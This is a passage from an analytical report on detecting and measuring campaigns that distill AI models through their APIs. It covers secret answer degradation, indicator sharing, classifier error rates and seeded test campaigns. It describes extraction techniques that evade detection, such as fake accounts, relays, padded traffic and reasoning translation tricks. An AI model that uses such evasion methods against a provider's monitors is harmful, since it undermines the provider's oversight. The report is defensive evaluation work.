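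Secrecy also prevents the provider from learning about its mistakes. Banned customers can appeal, and Anthropic overturned about 1,700 bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025, after about 52,000 appeals, but customers can't appeal a measure they don't know about. SecureWorld adds that, now that the advice is public, honest heavy users may reasonably wonder whether it applies to them. The exception for evaluators is only a partial solution, because an evaluator testing through an ordinary account may look like any other customer. If the measure is used on that account, the evaluator's scores could make the model seem less capable, and perhaps less dangerous, than it is.

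The number of innocent people this would affect depends on how sure a provider has to be before acting. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts, but *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the advice concerns malicious requests identified with high confidence. In the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, waiting for a check of cards and devices to support the suspicion would cut the number of honest customers affected from 999 to about 50.

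Secretly altering answers should require at least as much evidence as a ban, because fifty wrongly treated customers who can't complain are hard to justify. The provider would then alter answers instead of closing the account because closing it would make the operator switch to another. It could limit the alteration to requests that match the campaign, set an end date and keep a record so that it can tell and refund any customer it later clears. If the evidence is too weak for a ban, a visible limit or a question to the customer is fairer. Anthropic apologised after weakening some of Fable 5's answers without telling users, which also suggests caution.

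### Sharing between providers

The agencies list 12 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that DeepSeek distilled. When a campaign uses several providers, each sees less of it. If a campaign that would make up 10% of a traffic window at one provider is split evenly across four, so that it makes up 2.5% at each, the MMD signal at each is 16 times weaker. The parts can also look quite different from each other, as they did when Zhipu copied security skills.

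Providers can help one another without pooling their customers' prompts. If one shares a payment pattern, client name or fixed prompt it has found, the others can search their own records for it. Even a partial list of matching accounts can lead to the rest of the campaign, as in Khilar's tests. Warning one another about technical weaknesses also lets providers fix them before the operator tries to exploit them.

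Three competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, exchanged indicators of distillation in 2026. Anthropic had said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. It did not list them, so outsiders can't tell whether they would be enough to detect a campaign that uses different payment cards, addresses and prompts with each provider.

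According to RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China*, a White House memorandum of April 2026 proposed that the government also share intelligence with US AI companies and develop best practices for detecting and preventing large campaigns. This could help because intelligence agencies may know who owns a shell company when a provider sees only its name and payment card. But SecureWorld notes that the September advisory still did not specify who would organise sharing between companies or what legal protection they would have. Competitors that exchange customer information may worry about privacy law, and a joint decision to refuse a customer could raise antitrust questions.

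Sharing indicators among providers can also spread mistakes. If four providers automatically ban every account on a shared list, one provider's false positive could lock an honest company out of all four in a day. Providers should therefore respond to a shared indicator by checking their own records, not by automatically banning accounts. Each indicator also needs an expiry date, because a residential IP address that an operator used last month may now carry only a household's ordinary traffic.

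If a provider bans a group of accounts before telling other providers, the operator may move its traffic to them without warning. If the provider tells them first, one of them may act too soon and alert the operator. Providers could include in each warning a time before which recipients may search their records but not close accounts.

### Going public

Publishing reaches developers outside any private exchange. In its September report, Anthropic said it hoped its findings would help other developers recognise similar patterns on their own platforms. A public accusation can also put pressure on the company behind a campaign, but it is harder to withdraw than a ban and lets the operator remove the traces it describes. Providers therefore have reason to act before publishing and to leave out the evidence they still rely on.

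An accusation does not necessarily stop the copying either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported on 24 June that Anthropic had told US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. Anthropic later counted over 151 million exchanges from May to July, at least 122 million of which were not in the June figure. The campaign may have grown after the June count, or Anthropic may have found more of it in its records.

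## What providers have disclosed, and how to judge a detection programme

Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges grew about fivefold between June and September 2026. Outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from better detection because they don't know how well Anthropic's detectors work. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all described their defences since 2024, but mostly in general terms.

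### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's early measures restricted who could use its models. In July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from countries it does not serve, including China. In April 2025 it introduced organisation verification, which requires customers to provide a government-issued ID before they can use some advanced models. Both measures make accounts harder to obtain, but neither detects distillation.

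One of the earliest reported detections came from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. In 2024, its security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington research institute FDD, reports that after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI claimed DeepSeek had trained it partly on ChatGPT. Neither article gives the number of exchanges or describes what Microsoft noticed besides the volume.

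On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI said it looked for distillation with heuristics (simple rules), classifiers and manual review, and banned the accounts it caught. It also accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect answers automatically and using third-party routers to disguise their access. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the memo suggests that OpenAI's efforts had not eliminated the problem.

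That admission is useful, but it doesn't show how much the efforts achieved. Neither Just Security nor FDD reports a detection rate or an error rate from the memo. OpenAI's later account of the July 2026 campaign is easier to assess because it includes dates and user numbers.

### Google, xAI and Amazon

Google said in February 2026 that it had recognised an attack on Gemini "in real time", but that phrase leaves unclear how early it did so. The campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts. Google may have recognised the attack after the first few and protected Gemini's reasoning while the rest arrived, or only after 90,000. Both would count as real time if the campaign was still running, but the copier would have collected far more in the second case.

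John Hultquist of Google warned that smaller companies running their own models face the same risk, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. These companies probably have fewer staff to investigate and fewer past campaigns to learn from.

xAI has also accused Chinese companies of distilling its models, according to written testimony to the House committee by Mahmood (2026). An accusation implies that a company detected something, but it doesn't describe the method or its errors.

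Amazon holds the records for customers who use Claude through Bedrock, so an assessment of Anthropic's own monitoring may leave out much of that traffic. A full assessment would also have to cover what Amazon checks and what it passes on to Anthropic.

### Anthropic's programme

In February 2026, Anthropic said it had built several classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting systems" to find distillation in API traffic, along with tools for detecting coordination across many accounts. It published no error rates for any of them. In September, Anthropic said it had strengthened the classifiers when it launched Fable 5. It also said its systems can require proof of identity when they detect signs of resale or of use from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that fail this check.

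Anthropic may have found some of the campaigns in its reports without these systems. Its *Threat Intelligence* page, which describes its investigations team, lists four sources of leads: detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. If a partner's tip exposed a campaign, the case shows that Anthropic could investigate it, but not that its detectors would have found it.

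The company published its first overall results on 12 October 2026. The defences behind them have three parts, as 许 describes:

- limits on access to protected reasoning, including rules that stop older models from reading newer models' reasoning;
- a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning;
- tighter usage limits and charges for accounts that keep trying.

Anthropic reported that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, that distillers were harvesting about 90% to 99% less data, and that the classifier's false positive rate was below 0.1%. These are the most specific results any of the companies has released, but each needs some interpretation.

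### What fell by 90% to 99%

Anthropic's estimate refers to harvested reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them, which is another way of stating the same result. The range is wide. If distillers had previously obtained 100 billion reasoning tokens a month, they would now get between 1 billion and 10 billion.

The estimate also depends on Anthropic recognising the distillers. Suppose known distillers go from 100 billion tokens a month to 2 billion, an apparent fall of 98%. If some have moved to accounts that Anthropic doesn't recognise and extract 20 billion tokens a month there, the real total is 22 billion and the real fall is 78%. Anthropic might still be right about the general size of the change, because limits on access also work on accounts it hasn't identified. The figure therefore reflects the effect of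 those limits as well as detection.

A fall in extracted reasoning doesn't measure the other outputs a copier can collect, such as final answers, summaries, grades and new tasks. Anthropic's own experiment suggests that some of these are still valuable. According to 许, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A student trained on summaries scored 71.8%, solving 359 problems, 43 fewer than the first.

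The paper does not give the student's score before training, so readers cannot calculate how much of the benefit the summaries preserved. If that score was 60%, the summaries provided 11.8 of the 20.4 points gained with full reasoning, or 58%. If it was 70%, they provided only 1.8 of 10.4 points, or 17%.

The number of tokens is also an imperfect guide to what a competitor gains. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact" and says that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse. Extra data can also be redundant. One of Khilar's student models improved as much with 100 mathematics prompts as with 900, so cutting its data by 89% would have made no difference, though the same cut might remove almost all the improvement in a student learning a harder skill.

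The period is also vague. Anthropic refers to progress "in recent months" and calls the evidence early. It introduced the measures at different times, so some were in effect for only part of the period. When Anthropic published the results, the rule against editing earlier messages had covered new accounts for about six weeks, and the company had resumed charging for blocked requests only 18 days earlier.

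Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new protections and doesn't know how long the results will last, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). This limitation matters because the distillers in the estimate had probably built their software to defeat older defences. The unnamed laboratory that tried over 12,000 extraction techniques needed only a few to work. If each technique had an independent 1 in 5,000 chance of defeating the new defences, a laboratory that tried 12,000 would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one that worked.

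The classifier's known successes don't settle the matter either. It has reportedly blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags. Anthropic had already described both methods in September, so these successes show that the classifier can learn from past campaigns, but they are weaker evidence that it can detect a method it hasn't seen.

### The error rate and the bans

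A false positive rate below 0.1% means little without a detection rate, since a classifier that never flagged anything would have a false positive rate of zero. Neither 许 nor Radar Digital reports a detection rate. The classifier looks for attempts to obtain protected reasoning, so its error rate doesn't apply to detecting grading or bulk task generation, or to decisions to ban accounts.

The two-stage design makes a low false positive rate plausible. In a version that Anthropic described for other kinds of misuse, a classifier that uses little compute screens all the traffic and sends anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more. If the first stage flags 2% of honest requests and the second wrongly confirms 3% of those, the combined rate is 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.06%.

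The same arrangement reduces detection, because an extraction attempt escapes if either stage clears it. If the first stage catches 95% of attempts and the second confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. Improving the second stage can raise that to 95% at most.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a critique of restrictions on AI research, argues that Anthropic's refusals and classifiers have often flagged harmless work. The new figure could still be accurate. It concerns a different system, and the average could be low even if a few researchers triggered the classifier every day.

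The number of banned accounts is hard to interpret. It could rise because detection improved or because operators opened more accounts, and it would fall if a defence made operators give up. It also doesn't measure how many of the bans were mistakes.

The speed of the bans is more informative. Anthropic closed some accounts less than two hours after they began an attack, according to 许, and Radar Digital says this happened often. At the average rate on Alibaba's busiest day, an account would send about 72 exchanges in two hours. An operator using 20,000 accounts for two hours each would still collect about 1.4 million exchanges, nearly twice as many as passed through Zhipu's extraction system in ten days. Fast bans therefore help most when new accounts are expensive. The two-hour figure also leaves out accounts that Anthropic never caught.

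Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers, which is some evidence that it took the problem seriously. But a provider earns money from distillers until it detects them, so it has a commercial reason not to search too thoroughly. Customers and regulators should therefore judge a programme by its test results as well as by the provider's description of it.

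### Running test campaigns

A provider's own records don't show how many campaigns it missed, and checking random accounts would not help much. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a campaign, a random sample of 1,000 accounts would contain only one such account on average, and reviewers might not recognise it.

A provider can test its detection programme by running seeded campaigns, which are simulated extraction campaigns that it authorises and hides in its live traffic. A separate team opens accounts, buys virtual cards and residential proxies, and collects answers as someone copying the model would. The team can't use stolen cards, but a cooperative customer could lend it an API key to simulate the use of a stolen one. The detection staff should know that tests take place, but not when they start or which accounts they use.

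The campaigns need to vary, or the result will mostly reflect the kind that is easiest to detect. One might send a fixed prompt from 50 accounts, while another sends nine ordinary queries for every useful one. A third could relay requests from volunteers. The team should also run honest projects that resemble extraction, such as a benchmark spread over ten accounts, to see whether the provider bans them. Afterwards, the provider should remove the test traffic from the records it uses to define normal behaviour.

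The number of test campaigns limits how precisely a provider can measure its detection rate. If it detects 18 of 20, its measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Even detecting all 20 would be compatible with a true rate of 86%. A provider that runs five campaigns of each type will learn which types it nearly always misses, but can't claim a precise rate for any of them.

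Testers also tend to imitate methods they already know. The provider can reduce this problem by paying outsiders to design some of the campaigns and rewarding them for the answers they collect before anyone stops them.

### Measuring what the copier obtained

For each test campaign, the provider should record how much time passes and how many exchanges occur between the first harvesting request and the moment the campaign stops receiving useful answers. Measuring from the first alert would leave out the delay before that alert, which is the most important one. Measuring only until the first ban would be misleading if other accounts carried on.

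An evaluation has to count all the exchanges collected by campaigns that escaped detection. Suppose that, out of ten test campaigns, a provider stops nine after 1,000 exchanges each and misses one that collects 500,000. The detection rate is 90%, but the missed campaign obtained 98% of all the exchanges. The median loss would be only 1,000 exchanges, which looks excellent but doesn't reflect the missed campaign.

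The provider can then train a student model on what the testers collected, much as Anthropic did to compare full reasoning with summaries. If the student improves nearly as much as it would with all the answers the testers set out to collect, detection came too late. This test is expensive, so a provider might run it only for the abilities it most wants to protect.

### Counting mistakes

A provider should publish its errors per account as well as per request, along with the period they cover. It should also give separate figures for refusals, usage limits and bans, because a mistaken ban does far more harm than a mistaken refusal.

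Providers should break down false positive rates by type of customer. If the evaluators who test a service make up 0.1% of its accounts, and a detector wrongly flags half of them but nobody else, the overall false positive rate is only 0.05%. The provider could report that low rate even though the service had become nearly unusable for evaluators.

Reviewers who did not take part in the original decision can check a random sample of the flags. They should see the evidence before they learn what the provider did about it.

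### Checking where the traffic went

When measuring a ban's effect, a provider should subtract any activity that moves to other accounts. Suppose a ban removes 300,000 exchanges a day, and matching requests from other accounts rise by 180,000 a day over the next week. The net reduction is 120,000 a day, or 40% of the traffic the ban removed. An increase that began before the ban shouldn't be subtracted, since it may have another cause.

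Some traffic will leave the platform, as some of Zhipu's did when its staff gave up on Fable. For the team protecting Fable, this was a success, although the copying continued. Anthropic acknowledged the wider problem in October and urged other developers to build similar defences. Only other companies can measure the traffic that moves to them, so a provider would need their figures as well to show that it had reduced distillation overall.

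Just Security argues that private defences are triage, because banned operators replace their accounts within hours and face almost no other consequences. Anthropic's charges and tighter limits now add a small penalty, but only for requests it recognises. Measuring how long operators take to return, and how much traffic they bring back, would show whether that penalty makes a difference.

### Testing on later weeks

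A detector usually performs best on the traffic its designers used to build it. One version of Khilar's monitor caught more than a third of padded campaigns in the development weeks and none in the later weeks. Designers should settle the method and thresholds before testing them on traffic from later weeks that did not influence any design decision.

If the designers change the threshold after a poor result, they can't reuse those weeks for the next test and need new ones. Later weeks are especially informative after a provider has published its methods, because copiers have had time to respond. Anthropic could repeat its October estimate every quarter, using the same definition of a distiller and way of counting tokens. A lasting fall in the estimate would be much stronger evidence than a good result over a few months.

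### Comparing the disclosures

The table compares the three companies' disclosures with these tests. "Missing" means the result does not appear in the company statements or news reports discussed above. The companies may have measured some of these things privately.

| Test | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded campaigns on live traffic | Missing; used six AI models as attackers in internal tests | Missing | Missing |
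| Time before detection | About four weeks from earliest activity to full disruption in July 2026 | "Real time"; delay missing | Under two hours for some accounts; typical delay missing |
| Exchanges lost before detection | Missing; matching prompts given for two days | Missing; total prompts given | Missing; total exchanges given for several campaigns |
| Errors per request | Missing | Missing | Below 0.1% for the reasoning classifier, if the rate counts requests |
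| Errors per account | Missing | Missing | Missing for distillation bans |
| Traffic moving elsewhere | Missing | Missing | Described for Alibaba and Zhipu; amounts missing |
| Later weeks untouched by design | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Anthropic's figures get the most scrutiny here because it has disclosed the most, which doesn't mean its programme is weaker than the others. OpenAI's four-week figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's two-hour figure, because OpenAI's covers a whole campaign and Anthropic's covers individual accounts.

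Providers have a good reason to keep some results private. If a company announced that it caught 95% of campaigns with fixed prompts but only 10% of relays, copiers would know to use relays. The company could instead publish its error rates and average delays, which reveal little about how the detectors work, and show the detection rate for each type of campaign only to an independent auditor.
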